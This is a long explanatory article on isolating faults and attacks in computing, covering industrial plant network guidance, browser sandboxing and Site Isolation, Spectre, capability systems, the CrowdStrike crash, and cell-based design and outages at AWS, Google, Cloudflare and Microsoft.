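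Under the 2026 guidance, operators should justify each connection in writing before they build it. They should state its purpose, name the person responsible, and consider whether it would make the plant depend on an outside service. They should check, among other cases, whether the failure of a business system could stop a physical process.

The NCSC also wants every operator to have a tested plan for isolating the plant. The options in that plan depend on how well the operator has already divided the network.

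| Existing design | What the operator can disconnect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Few internal boundaries | All outside connections | The plant alone |
| Separate, controlled connections | The affected supplier or service | Other connections |
| Physically enforced one-way links | Everything except those links | Outgoing readings and security records |

The first choice resembles Colonial's, except that a plant prepared for isolation could continue to operate. Under the second, a waterworks that learned of an intrusion at its pump contractor could disconnect only that contractor. Good internal boundaries therefore limit the disruption from responding to a false alarm as well as the damage from a real attack. For large companies, the NCSC also recommends a plan for isolating many sites together, with exceptions for data whose loss would be dangerous.

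Plans to isolate a plant can fail in practice. A contractor who normally repairs equipment remotely may not have agreed to send anyone to the site, and a plant that has never run without its outside connections may turn out to need one of them. Testing the isolation before an emergency can reveal these problems, but the tests may interrupt service.

### Operators' objections

Plant equipment often stays in use long after the manufacturer stops supporting its software. Replacing a working controller costs money and may require a shutdown, and a faulty update can cause one. Encryption is not always feasible, particularly where a safety system has to react very quickly.

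NCSC accepts these constraints and presents its advice as goals instead of minimum requirements. It suggests putting modern filters around old equipment, because staff can update or replace a filter without disturbing the machinery behind it. But this makes security depend more on the boundary. In Poland, attackers got in through the boundary devices, some of which had gone for long periods without fixes for known flaws. NCSC calls segmentation around obsolete equipment temporary and wants operators to set a date for replacing the equipment. Owners of American nuclear plants similarly relied on cable wraps that later failed their tests.

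Cost is a weaker objection to fixing several of the failures in these cases, because changing a default password or requiring a second proof of identity costs far less than replacing a controller. These changes still take work at hundreds of unstaffed sites, and engineers must be able to find the new passwords in an emergency.

Colonial had money to spend on security. Blount told senators that the company had spent more than $200 million on its computer systems over five years and that its owners had never refused funds for security. A senator pointed out that Colonial had paid those owners $670 million in 2018. The company had postponed a government security review, citing the pandemic and an office move. Blount thought the review, which was based on a questionnaire, would probably not have found the forgotten account.

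Small operators have a stronger case. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* objects that the advice is abstract and requires expertise that the smallest sites generally lack. Waterfall sells one-way links and would benefit if more operators bought equipment instead of hiring specialists. Still, a town waterworks with a few employees cannot easily assess every connection, monitor its network and rehearse isolation. It may be better off with fewer connections, even if somebody has to drive out to read the meters.

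## Web browsers and the isolation of programs on one machine

A web browser runs code from every site its user visits, on the same machine as the user's files and passwords. In 2008 Google's Chrome began to render web pages in processes with very few rights, so that a malicious page could take over its process without gaining control of the computer. In 2018 researchers showed that a page could read other data in its own process, and Google changed Chrome to give each site a separate process. Most other software is much less divided. In July 2024 a faulty update to a security product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because part of the product ran in the kernel, where one fault can stop the whole machine.

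### Memory, processes and the kernel

A computer's memory is a row of numbered cells that hold both the running programs and their data. Without restrictions, any program could read or overwrite the cells of any other. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe a simple way to prevent this. The processor keeps two numbers for each running program: the lowest cell it may use, called the base, and the number of cells it may use, called the bound. If the base is 40,000 and the bound is 10,000, the program can use cells 40,000 to 49,999, and the processor blocks it from reading cell 52,000.

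This works only if the program cannot change its own base and bound. Only one program, the supervisor, can set them, and the processor has a switch that is on only while the supervisor is running. The modern equivalent of the supervisor is the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A *process* is a running program with its own share of memory. It must send a request to the kernel to open a file or send data over the network, and these requests are the openings in its boundary. A sandbox makes the kernel block most of them, and developers build sandboxes for AI agents in much the same way.

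Saltzer and Schroeder thought that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so they proposed eight principles to make flaws rarer and less serious. One was least privilege, which they said gives designers "a rationale for where to install the firewalls". In their airline example, a reservations clerk can book or cancel a seat for a passenger whose name the clerk already has, but only the boarding agent can print the flight's full passenger list. Another principle was to share as few mechanisms as possible between users, because information can leak through anything they share. Spectre later exploited a shared mechanism inside the processor.

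### OpenSSH's monitor and child

Separate processes protect programs from one another, but a large program may have rights that most of its code never needs. OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer remotely, used to keep the administrator's full rights throughout a session, so a flaw in almost any part of it could give someone who had not logged in control of the whole machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the program into two processes, a technique called *privilege separation*.

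One process, the child, handles all the network traffic. Before login, it has no special rights and no access to files. The other process, the monitor, keeps the administrator's rights and acts for the child on request. For example, the server must prove its identity by signing a message with a secret key. The child sends the message to the monitor, which returns the signature, so an intruder who takes control of the child cannot copy the key.

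The monitor also tracks the login's progress. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, and it shuts down if the child sends one that is not allowed at that stage. Once the user has logged in, the monitor replaces the child with a new process that has only that user's rights.

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Two-thirds of the code, including the outside libraries it used, then ran without special rights. They estimated that two-thirds of future flaws would give an intruder no extra rights, which assumes that flaws are spread evenly through the code. They also examined five past flaws, which are better evidence. Each could have given an intruder the administrator's rights, and the division would have prevented this in every case. One was in a compression library from another supplier, so nobody could have found it by inspecting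 OpenSSH's own code.

The division had almost no effect on speed because the two processes exchange only short messages. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. But an intruder who took control of the child process could still open network connections from it or try to use up the machine's resources.

### How Chrome draws a page

A browser is harder to divide than a login program because it has to interpret complicated material from strangers, including images, fonts and programs in JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. In 2008, most browsers did all this in one process with the user's full rights. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis put the cost of setting up a malicious website at about $5. In an earlier study, they attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

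Chrome does its risky work in a *rendering engine*, which runs in a sandbox. A separate *browser process* has the same access to the computer as the user. *Security Architecture* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) compares the browser process to a supervisor that checks the rendering engine's requests.

When the user opens a page, the browser process fetches it from the network and passes it to the rendering engine. The rendering engine works out the layout, runs the JavaScript and produces a picture of the page, but it has no direct access to the screen. It sends the picture to the browser process, which copies it into the part of the window reserved for pages. The browser process also receives the user's keystrokes first and forwards only those meant for the page. An attacker who takes over the rendering engine therefore cannot use it to record what the user types into other programs.

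Some pages need more than this, and the browser process handles each request differently.

| Request | Response of the browser process |
|---|---|
| Fetch an address | Fetches it from the web, but normally refuses if it is a file on the user's disk |
| Upload a file | Shows a file picker and allows only the files that the user selects |
| Save a download | Saves it in a download folder and blocks certain dangerous file names |
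| Show the site's icon | Sends the icon to the rendering engine for decoding, then displays the pixels that come back |

The icon takes an indirect route because image decoders have often had flaws. If the browser process decoded the icon itself, a malicious image might let an attacker take control of that process, which has all the user's rights.

Before the first public release, the developers found a flaw in their browser that tested this design. A malicious page could use a feature of XML, a data format, to insert the contents of other files into itself. The rendering engine should have blocked this but passed the requests on to the browser process. The browser process refused to read files from the user's disk, but it fetched pages from other websites. It could not refuse those requests without breaking ordinary pages, which often include images from other sites.

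### The estimate of 38 flaws in 54

To estimate how much the division would help, Barth and colleagues took 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. They worked out which part of Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, each flaw would have been in. The 54 most serious flaws let an attacker run any code on the user's machine.

| Location of the flaw in Chromium | Serious flaws |
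|---|---|
| Rendering engine | 38 |
| Browser process | 11 |
| Unclassified | 5 |

On this count, the sandbox would have contained 70% of the serious flaws. Leaving out the five unclassified flaws would raise the figure to 78%. The lower figure is fairer, because four of those five involved plug-ins, and Chromium ran plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox with the user's full rights.

Eight of the 11 flaws in the browser process came from passing badly checked input to the operating system. More sandboxing would probably not have contained them, because some part of the browser has to make requests to the operating system.

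The researchers had worked on Chrome for Google. They acknowledged that counting flaws is an imperfect measure, since a single entry for Firefox could represent 20 or 30 separate bugs. The estimate also assumes that the sandbox works as intended.

The design aimed only to keep an attacker from installing malware, reading files or recording keystrokes in other programs. An attacker who captured a rendering engine could still obtain the browser's saved passwords and every site's cookies, the small pieces of data that keep users logged in. This gap mattered more as people moved their email, photographs and bank records from their own disks to websites.

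### Reading memory with Spectre

Attackers usually needed a flaw in the browser to get another site's data. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that a web page could read data it should not see by exploiting speculative execution, a technique processors use to save time.

A value can take several hundred processor cycles to arrive from memory. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts what the program will do next and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched in the meantime stays in the *cache*, a small, fast store for recently used data.

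Suppose a program has a list of 16 values and checks that any requested position is within the list. An attacker could proceed as follows.

1. The attacker requests valid positions many times, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests position 5,000, where the memory happens to contain a letter of a password. The attacker has also pushed the length of the list out of the cache, so the check takes a long time.
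3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the letter, which the computer represents as the number 83. The program's next instruction uses that number to choose one of 256 blocks in a second list, so the processor fetches block 83.
4. The check fails. The processor discards its work, but block 83 is still in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each block. Block 83 arrives fastest, so the letter must be number 83, a capital S.

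The attacker then repeats this for position 5,001 and those after it. Kocher and colleagues wrote JavaScript that read the memory of the browser process running it. They confirmed the underlying weakness on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips.

JavaScript normally keeps a page within its own data by checking each access, and Spectre bypasses those checks. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine at Google, concluded in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that untrusted code could read all the memory in its process. They knew of no complete remedy in software.

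### One process for each site

Most browser makers first reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages, in some cases to a thousandth of a second, to make small time differences harder to measure. But an attacker can amplify a small difference until even a coarse clock can detect it. Developers also changed how browsers translate JavaScript, which slowed some tasks by up to 15% and did not block every variant of the attack.

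Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) describe a different approach in *Site Isolation*. It assumes that a page can read everything in its process, so it keeps other sites' data out of that process. Chrome already used roughly one rendering engine per tab, but a page often contains frames from other sites, such as an advertisement or a payment form, and these shared the page's process. Under Site Isolation, Chrome draws each frame in a process reserved for that frame's site, and the browser process passes permitted messages between frames.

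The browser process also has to check what each process receives. A malicious page might request a bank statement as if it were an image. The browser process tries to recognise the formats that usually carry private data and withholds them from other sites' processes. It cannot withhold all images and scripts, because sites legitimately use one another's.

Two addresses that belong to the same site, such as mail.example.com and shop.example.com, can still share a process. Up to 13.4% of page loads used a feature that lets a page change the exact address it counts as belonging to, and stricter boundaries might have broken those pages.

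Google measured the cost over two weeks in October 2018 by comparing groups of Windows users with and without Site Isolation.

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Rendering processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Memory per rendering process, median | 87 MB | 42 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
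| Time until a page begins to appear, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same when going back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

The median number of processes rose by more than 40%, but total memory use rose by only about 12%, because each process did less work. The increase in memory could be much larger for a single page with many frames from other sites. One gaming site, opened alone, needed ten processes and 89% more memory.

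Most pages appeared almost as quickly as before, because Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the network. When the user goes back to a page that is already on the computer, starting the process often does cause a delay. The implementation also took a large engineering effort, at almost 450,000 lines of code.

Chrome's developers received nine reports of flaws that let one site bypass the rules protecting another's data in the six months before they introduced Site Isolation, and two in the six months after. Site Isolation contained both of the later flaws. These numbers are small, and researchers may have started looking for other kinds of flaws. They did find other ways past the protection, including 14 flaws that exposed images or media from other sites and one that let an attacker's page share a process with the site it targeted.

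Site Isolation does not stop attacks that read memory across process boundaries or from the kernel, so Chrome relies on the processor and the operating system to prevent those. Where Site Isolation was on, Chrome restored the precise clocks and removed the JavaScript changes. This recovered some speed but made Chrome depend more on the process boundary. AI that is better at exploiting software flaws makes it riskier to rely on any single boundary, including this one.

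Browsers have adopted site isolation unevenly. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome isolates all sites on desktop computers by default, but on Android it began with only the sites that users log in to. Mozilla began to introduce its own version in Firefox in 2021, The Hacker News (2021) reports. Researchers have continued to find ways to use Spectre against browsers. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes an exploit that worked on both Safari and Chrome, and another that stole login tokens from web applications in Firefox.

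### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need to take over a privileged process if the process will do what the attacker wants on request. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. They could name a file to receive extra output for finding errors. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it stored statistics on its own use, which also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the extra output, the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to change that file, even though the customer didn't.

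Hardy explains that it would have been hard to solve this by checking names, because the company would have had to update the compiler whenever it added a sensitive file, and some customers might have had good reason to write in that directory. His solution was a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

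Chrome's file picker follows a similar principle, because when users select a file they also permit its upload. The original design protected cookies less well. A compromised rendering engine could request another site's cookies, and the browser process would provide them because it did not separate the rights of different sites. With Site Isolation, the browser process can check each request against the site to which the rendering process belongs.

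### Dividing a process with RLBox and CHERI

A rendering engine contains many third-party libraries for tasks such as decoding images and arranging letters. A flaw in one library can expose everything else in the same process. Running each library in its own process would use more memory and slow down frequent exchanges with the browser, so Firefox uses a tool called RLBox to isolate some of them within the same process. Mozilla first used RLBox in a release in 2020, to isolate a font library, and later added others, including libraries for spelling and audio.

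RLBox can translate a library through WebAssembly, a program format that confines each program to its own block of memory. The effect is like that of a base and bound, but the translation builds the limits into the library's code instead of relying on the processor to check them. RLBox also marks every value from the library as untrusted. Firefox's developers must deal with each marked value explicitly before the rest of the browser can use it, usually by writing a check, although they can still write a bad one. If a captured font library reports that a letter is four billion pixels wide, a good check rejects the number before Firefox tries to reserve memory for it.

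RLBox can keep a compromised library from overwriting the rest of the browser. However, the library still runs in the same process as the code around it, and the conclusion of Mcilroy and colleagues suggests that RLBox therefore cannot reliably protect secrets from an attack like Spectre.

CHERI, a set of additions to processors, builds capabilities into the hardware. Programs normally refer to data with a pointer, which is the number of a memory cell. A flawed program can add to that number and reach almost anything in its process. A CHERI capability also records where the data begins and ends and what the program may do with it. If one compartment shares a 16-byte name with another, the processor blocks the other from reading a seventeenth byte. The processor also marks each genuine capability with a separate tag, so a program cannot forge one by writing the right numbers into memory.

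In *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023) tried two ways of dividing existing programs on Morello, an Arm chip with CHERI.

| | Replace shared pointers with capabilities | Put shared data in one common block |
|---|---|---|
| Work for developers | Often high for large compartments | Low, since they only mark shared data and the calls between compartments |
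| Access to shared data | Only the items that one part passes to the other | Everything in the block, all the time |
| Number of compartments that can share data | No fixed limit | Two |

They found the effect on speed was similar to that of other methods for dividing a single process. The second approach takes less work but gives up some of the precision that CHERI provides. It could still be a reasonable first step for a large program that is impractical to rewrite.

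### Why most software remains undivided

The survey by Lefeuvre and colleagues found that compartmentalisation is still not common engineering practice. For example, researchers have long advised developers to isolate the secret keys in encryption software, but the leading encryption libraries have not adopted a workable way to do it.

The survey separates the work into three problems. Developers must decide which parts of a program should have which rights, express that decision in the code, and enforce it while the program runs. Most research addresses only one or two of these problems, so a developer who adopts a new technique still has to solve the others. Production systems mostly rely on older, heavier mechanisms.

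Automation would reduce the work of dividing a program by hand, but a tool can detect that data passes from the key store to the network code without detecting whether it should. If the tool permits every existing flow, it may leave a path to the keys. The survey concludes that greater automation tends to save developers effort but reduce security.

Dividing a program can also slow it down. Kressel and colleagues cite a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that aims to divide applications into very small compartments while slowing them by less than 5%. But OpenSSH and Chrome show that dividing a program can take a great deal of skilled work even when it barely slows the program. Browsers are probably unusual in receiving that work, because they constantly run strangers' code and large organisations fund their development. Many other programs are less exposed and have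 smaller budgets.

One of the survey's authors works for SCI Semiconductor, which develops CHERI chips and would benefit from wider adoption. This is a reason for some caution about the survey's recommendations, but less about its finding that few programs have adopted the research.

### The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

The kernel keeps processes separate, but the Windows and Linux kernels have few internal boundaries. Lim, Eyers and colleagues explain in *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (2024) that the kernel's essential functions share one memory space with device drivers and other additions. A flaw in a Wi-Fi driver can therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine.

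Linux has about 24 million lines of code, and researchers discovered more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in five years. Nobody can realistically prove all of it correct. One project spent 11 person-years on a proof for a kernel of about 9,000 lines, and at that rate Linux would take roughly 29,000 person-years. Microkernels move drivers into separate processes, but frequent switching between those processes can make these kernels slower.

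On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a new configuration file for Falcon, a product that ran partly inside the Windows kernel. The file required the program to examine 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows shut down the machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half. By then many machines were crashing at every start before they could download a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand.

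If Falcon had run as an ordinary process, the same mistake would have stopped only Falcon. The machine would have been without its protection for a while, but the airline or hospital using it could have kept working. Security companies ran their products in the kernel so that they could start early, observe the whole system and resist malware that tried to turn them off. However, this left the rest of Windows with no protection from faults in Falcon.

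There was also no boundary between machines. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, so a single fault crashed millions of computers. If the company had started with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. It has since begun to release such files in stages. Waiting delays protection, because the files help to detect new attacks, but even an hour's wait after the first stage would probably have revealed this fault.

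In November 2024 Microsoft announced a programme to make Windows more resilient. The next year it required security companies in its partner scheme to release updates gradually, and introduced a way for machines that cannot start to download a repair over the network. It also began offering selected companies a preview of an interface that would let their products run outside the kernel. Apple had introduced a similar interface for Macs in 2019.

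The preview did not ban other companies' drivers from the Windows kernel. Security products that move out of the kernel will need to get enough information about the system through the interface, quickly enough to stop an attack. Their makers will also want Microsoft's own security product to follow the same rules. Microsoft promised European regulators in 2009 that rival security products would have the same access to Windows as its own, so it would probably have to move its own product out of the kernel before it could exclude its rivals' products.

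## Cloud services and the AWS outage of October 2025

Cloud companies rent out computers and software over the internet. They spread their equipment across separate locations, and some also run a service as several independent copies. On 20 October 2025 a fault in the address records of one database disrupted the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) for more than 14 hours, while most services in its other regions kept working. Google Cloud failed worldwide in June 2025, as did Cloudflare in November, because each had sent faulty data to all its locations almost at once.

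### Regions, zones and the control plane

A *region* is a group of data centres in one area, such as Northern Virginia or London. It contains several *availability zones*, each with its own buildings and power supply. A customer can run copies of a program in two zones so that it keeps running if there is a fire in one building. To keep it running through the loss of a whole region, the customer needs a copy in another region, which costs more and takes longer to keep up to date.

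Cloud engineers also distinguish the *control plane*, software that configures the rest of the system, for example by creating a new machine or assigning a customer to it, from the *data plane*, which handles everyday requests. Control planes are more likely to fail, according to AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), so the data plane should be able to keep running on the last instructions it received. The Polish wind farms that kept generating without remote control worked this way.

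A power failure in London on 20 October 2026 tested the boundary between zones. Google had disconnected one of a data centre's two power feeds for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other (Google Cloud, 2026). The controller for the backup generators measured voltage on the wrong side of the open circuit breaker, so it detected power on the disconnected feed and did not start the generators. A spare controller ran the same logic and failed in the same way. The batteries ran out within minutes, and most customers waited about six hours for service to return.

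The other two zones never lost power, but many of their customers had errors too. Programs moving out of the failed zone used up the spare capacity, and control-plane software for the whole region kept calling components that had stopped responding. One product, Apigee X, kept three copies of its data so that it could survive the loss of any one zone, but a scheduling mistake had put two of the three in the zone that failed. Google found no effects outside the London region.

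### A separate pool of connections for each service

Software engineers use "bulkhead" for a much smaller division, inside a single program. A program that calls other services keeps a pool of connections and uses one for each call until the reply arrives. If one service stops replying, calls to it fill the pool until no connections are left for other calls. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* recommends a separate pool for each service.

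Suppose an online shop has 100 connections and asks another service for product recommendations 50 times a second. The number of connections in use is

connections = calls per second × seconds per call.

The recommendations need five connections when each call takes a tenth of a second, but 500 if the recommendation service slows down and each call takes ten seconds. The slow calls then use up every free connection within about two seconds, and customers can no longer pay, even though the payment service still works.

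If the recommendations have their own pool of 20 connections, they can fill only that pool. The shop then shows its pages without recommendations and uses the other 80 connections for payments and everything else. But on a normal day, 15 of those 20 connections are idle, and they are unavailable for payments even during a rush. Microsoft advises against the pattern where this inefficiency is unacceptable or the extra complexity is unnecessary.

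### Cells

A *cell* is a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and database, that handles some of the customers. A router uses an identifier, such as the customer's account number, to send each request to the right cell. If ten cells each serve a tenth of the customers, a bad update to one cell leaves the other 90% of customers unaffected.

AWS asks whether it is better for every customer to have 5% of their requests fail, or for 5% of customers to have all their requests fail. The average failure rate is the same. Customers who can retry would probably prefer the first, but when an undivided service crashes, it often fails for everyone. The choice is then between an outage for one cell's customers and an outage for all customers.

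AWS also argues that cells make failures rarer and shorter. Engineers can give each cell a maximum size and test it until it breaks, which is impractical for a whole service with millions of customers. When a cell fails, they have fewer machines to examine.

The cells still share a router, so AWS advises keeping it as simple as possible. They may also depend on the same outside service, and AWS warns that cells are not meant to protect against its failure.

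A company can divide 30 machines into ten cells of three without buying more, but it must then keep more of their capacity spare. If all 30 share the work and one fails, the other 29 each take on about 3% more. In a cell of three, the remaining two each take on 50% more. To survive one breakdown, the machines in a cell can therefore run at only 67% of their capacity, compared with 97% in the shared group. Work that would fill 29 machines needs 15 cells, or 45 machines instead of 30. Larger cells need less spare capacity, but more customers are affected if one fails.

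### Shuffle sharding

Some failures begin with a single customer. An attacker may flood a customer's website with traffic, or a customer may send a "poison request" that crashes any server that handles it. If eight servers share all the work, the request can crash them one after another until all eight are down. If the servers are split into four fixed pairs, each serving a quarter of the customers, the request crashes only one pair, and only that quarter of the customers lose service.

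AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes how to reduce this loss without adding servers. Each customer gets a random pair of servers instead of a fixed one. Eight servers form 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 different pairs. Of these, one is identical to a given customer's pair, 12 share one server with it, and 15 share none.

| Servers that two customers share | Random pairs | Four fixed pairs |
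|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/28 (4%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| One | 12/28 (43%) | 0 |
| None | 15/28 (54%) | 3/4 (75%) |

A poison request therefore cuts off about 4% of the other customers instead of 25%. The 43% who share one server keep their service only if their software retries on their other server and that server can handle the extra work. An earlier AWS article, *Shuffle Sharding*, gives 56 pairs instead of 28 because it counts each pair twice.

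The number of possible combinations grows quickly with more servers. Route 53, the AWS service that looks up internet addresses, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS makes sure that no two domains share more than two servers. If a flood of traffic against one domain disables all four of its servers, every other domain still has at least two that work.

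The advantage shrinks if several customers cause trouble at once. Two harmful customers with no server in common disable four of the eight servers, and 6 of the 28 pairs, or 21%, lose both their servers. With three such customers, 54% of the pairs do. With fixed pairs, the losses would be 50% for two harmful customers and 75% for three.

Shuffle sharding does not change the average loss from ordinary breakdowns, but it replaces an occasional large loss with a small one every time two servers fail. With fixed pairs, two random failures among the eight servers have a one in seven chance of hitting both servers in a pair, which cuts off a quarter of the customers. Otherwise nobody loses service. With many customers on random pairs, any two failures cut off about one customer in 28, which is also the average loss with fixed pairs.

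Random pairs can be worse for secrecy. Suppose a malicious customer takes control of both its servers and can read the data of everyone who uses either one. That exposes a quarter of the customers if the pairs are fixed, but 13/28, or 46%, if they are random, because customers who share only one of the two servers are also exposed. The method also does not help if all the servers run the same faulty software or rely on the same database.

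### An empty address record

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS's customers and many of AWS's own services use. To connect to it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. DNS returns the addresses of machines that distribute requests among the database's servers. AWS constantly adds and removes these machines, so it had automated updates to the DNS records.

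One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan for the records. Three others, called Enactors, ran in separate zones, and each looked for the newest plan and applied it. Any one of them could do the job if the others failed, but all three changed the same records. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains how this led to the outage.

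1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main regional address with its own, much older one.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now in use.
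5. The address record was left empty. With the active plan missing, none of the Enactors could apply another, and engineers had to repair the record by hand.

The spare Enactors protected against the loss of a zone, but they also made this fault possible, because it required one Enactor to overtake another. Repeating the check immediately before each change would probably have prevented it.

### Twelve more hours after the repair

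AWS gives the times in Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | The record becomes empty, and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the problem to the address records |
| 2:25 a.m. | They finish restoring the records |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start some new virtual machines again |
| 10:36 a.m. | New machines receive their network settings at normal speed |
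| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Engineers repaired the original fault in about two and a half hours, so more than 80% of the disruption came afterwards. Most of the delay began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Its management software must check each physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and cannot start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. These checks needed DynamoDB, so more and more leases expired during the outage. Virtual machines already running were unaffected.

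When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the software put each failed attempt back in the queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can renew 100 leases a second and abandons any attempt after 60 seconds. A queue of 10,000 takes 100 seconds, so 4,000 attempts expire while waiting and return to the queue. If the software also spends time on the expired attempts, it may never catch up. Admitting 5,000 leases at a time would keep the wait below 60 seconds.

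AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management computers to clear their queues. The leases recovered, but the new machines then needed network settings, which created another backlog.

That backlog also disrupted the load balancers, which distribute traffic among customers' machines. Automatic health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, marked them as faulty and removed them, then restored them when a later check succeeded. The extra work overloaded the checking system, which then took the healthy capacity of whole zones out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal. As in the Iberian blackout, equipment meant to isolate a fault had disconnected healthy parts and made the shortage worse.

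### What crossed the regional boundary

Dividing the region into zones gave no protection against this failure, because every zone used the same regional address for DynamoDB. The separation between regions gave much better protection. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes took longer to pass to and from Virginia.

Many customers had no such copy. The failure disabled the messaging service Signal for hours and interrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of the same database in the eastern United States that also affected other AWS services that depended on it.

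Three AWS services had problems that reached beyond Virginia:

- Some customers could not sign in to the management website for other regions, because their sign-in method depended on Virginia.
- Customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world with one common type of credential. A defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia, whatever region the customer was using.
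- The support website moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information sent back invalid answers, and the website locked out legitimate users. Its designers had prepared for that system to give no answer, but not for a wrong one.

These failures lasted less than three hours, but they affected tools that customers needed to move their work elsewhere or ask for help. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors in every region until it could correct them. The regional boundary had contained this instance of the fault, but the other regions had been running the same automation and so had the same weakness.

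### Faulty data at Google and Cloudflare

On 29 May 2025 Google began installing new code in Service Control, a program that checks whether customers' requests are within their permitted limits. Each region had its own copy of the program and its own database, and Google released the code one region at a time. According to Google's incident report, reprinted by its customer Ventrata, this gradual release did not expose a fault in the code. The faulty part ran only when the program processed a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet.

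On 12 June somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google copied it to every region "within seconds", according to the report quoted by Willison (2025). Each region's program read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again. The outage affected Gmail and Google Drive as well as customers such as Spotify, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. The regions had separate programs and databases, but the policy data passed freely between them.

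Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks harmful requests. One of its programs estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot, using a file of characteristics that Cloudflare sends to all its machines every few minutes. The file normally listed about 60 characteristics, and the program had room for 200. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries and pushed it over that limit. The program crashed, and visitors saw error pages. CrowdStrike's faulty file had crashed Windows in much the same way the year before.

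The fault was harder to diagnose because Cloudflare was changing the permissions one part of the database at a time. Every five minutes, a new file came from either a changed or an unchanged part, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time (Cloudflare, 2025). They restored most traffic after about three hours.

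An older version of the traffic software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people. Running two versions changed how the software failed but did not prevent the failure. Most customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had stopped working.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

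On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service and many of its other office products failed. The disruption reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Resellers told Haranas that the outage lasted more than 24 hours and cost customers millions of dollars (*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026).

Microsoft (2026) traced its November outage to a hidden Windows defect that made some of its network servers stop responding under heavy load. That day, maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved traffic from Teams onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. As servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic to others. Greenbaum (2026) reports in *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage* that the failure then spread across groups of servers.

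Moving traffic helps only while the remaining servers have room for it. If ten groups of servers each run at 85% of capacity and one fails, the other nine can share its work by running at 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would need to run at 106%, so all of them become overloaded. If each group had kept its own customers, as cells do, the two failures would have cut off 20% of customers without affecting the rest. But customers of a failed cell have to wait for its repair, even when other cells have room for them. A company can combine the two approaches by moving traffic only up to a fixed limit and refusing the rest.

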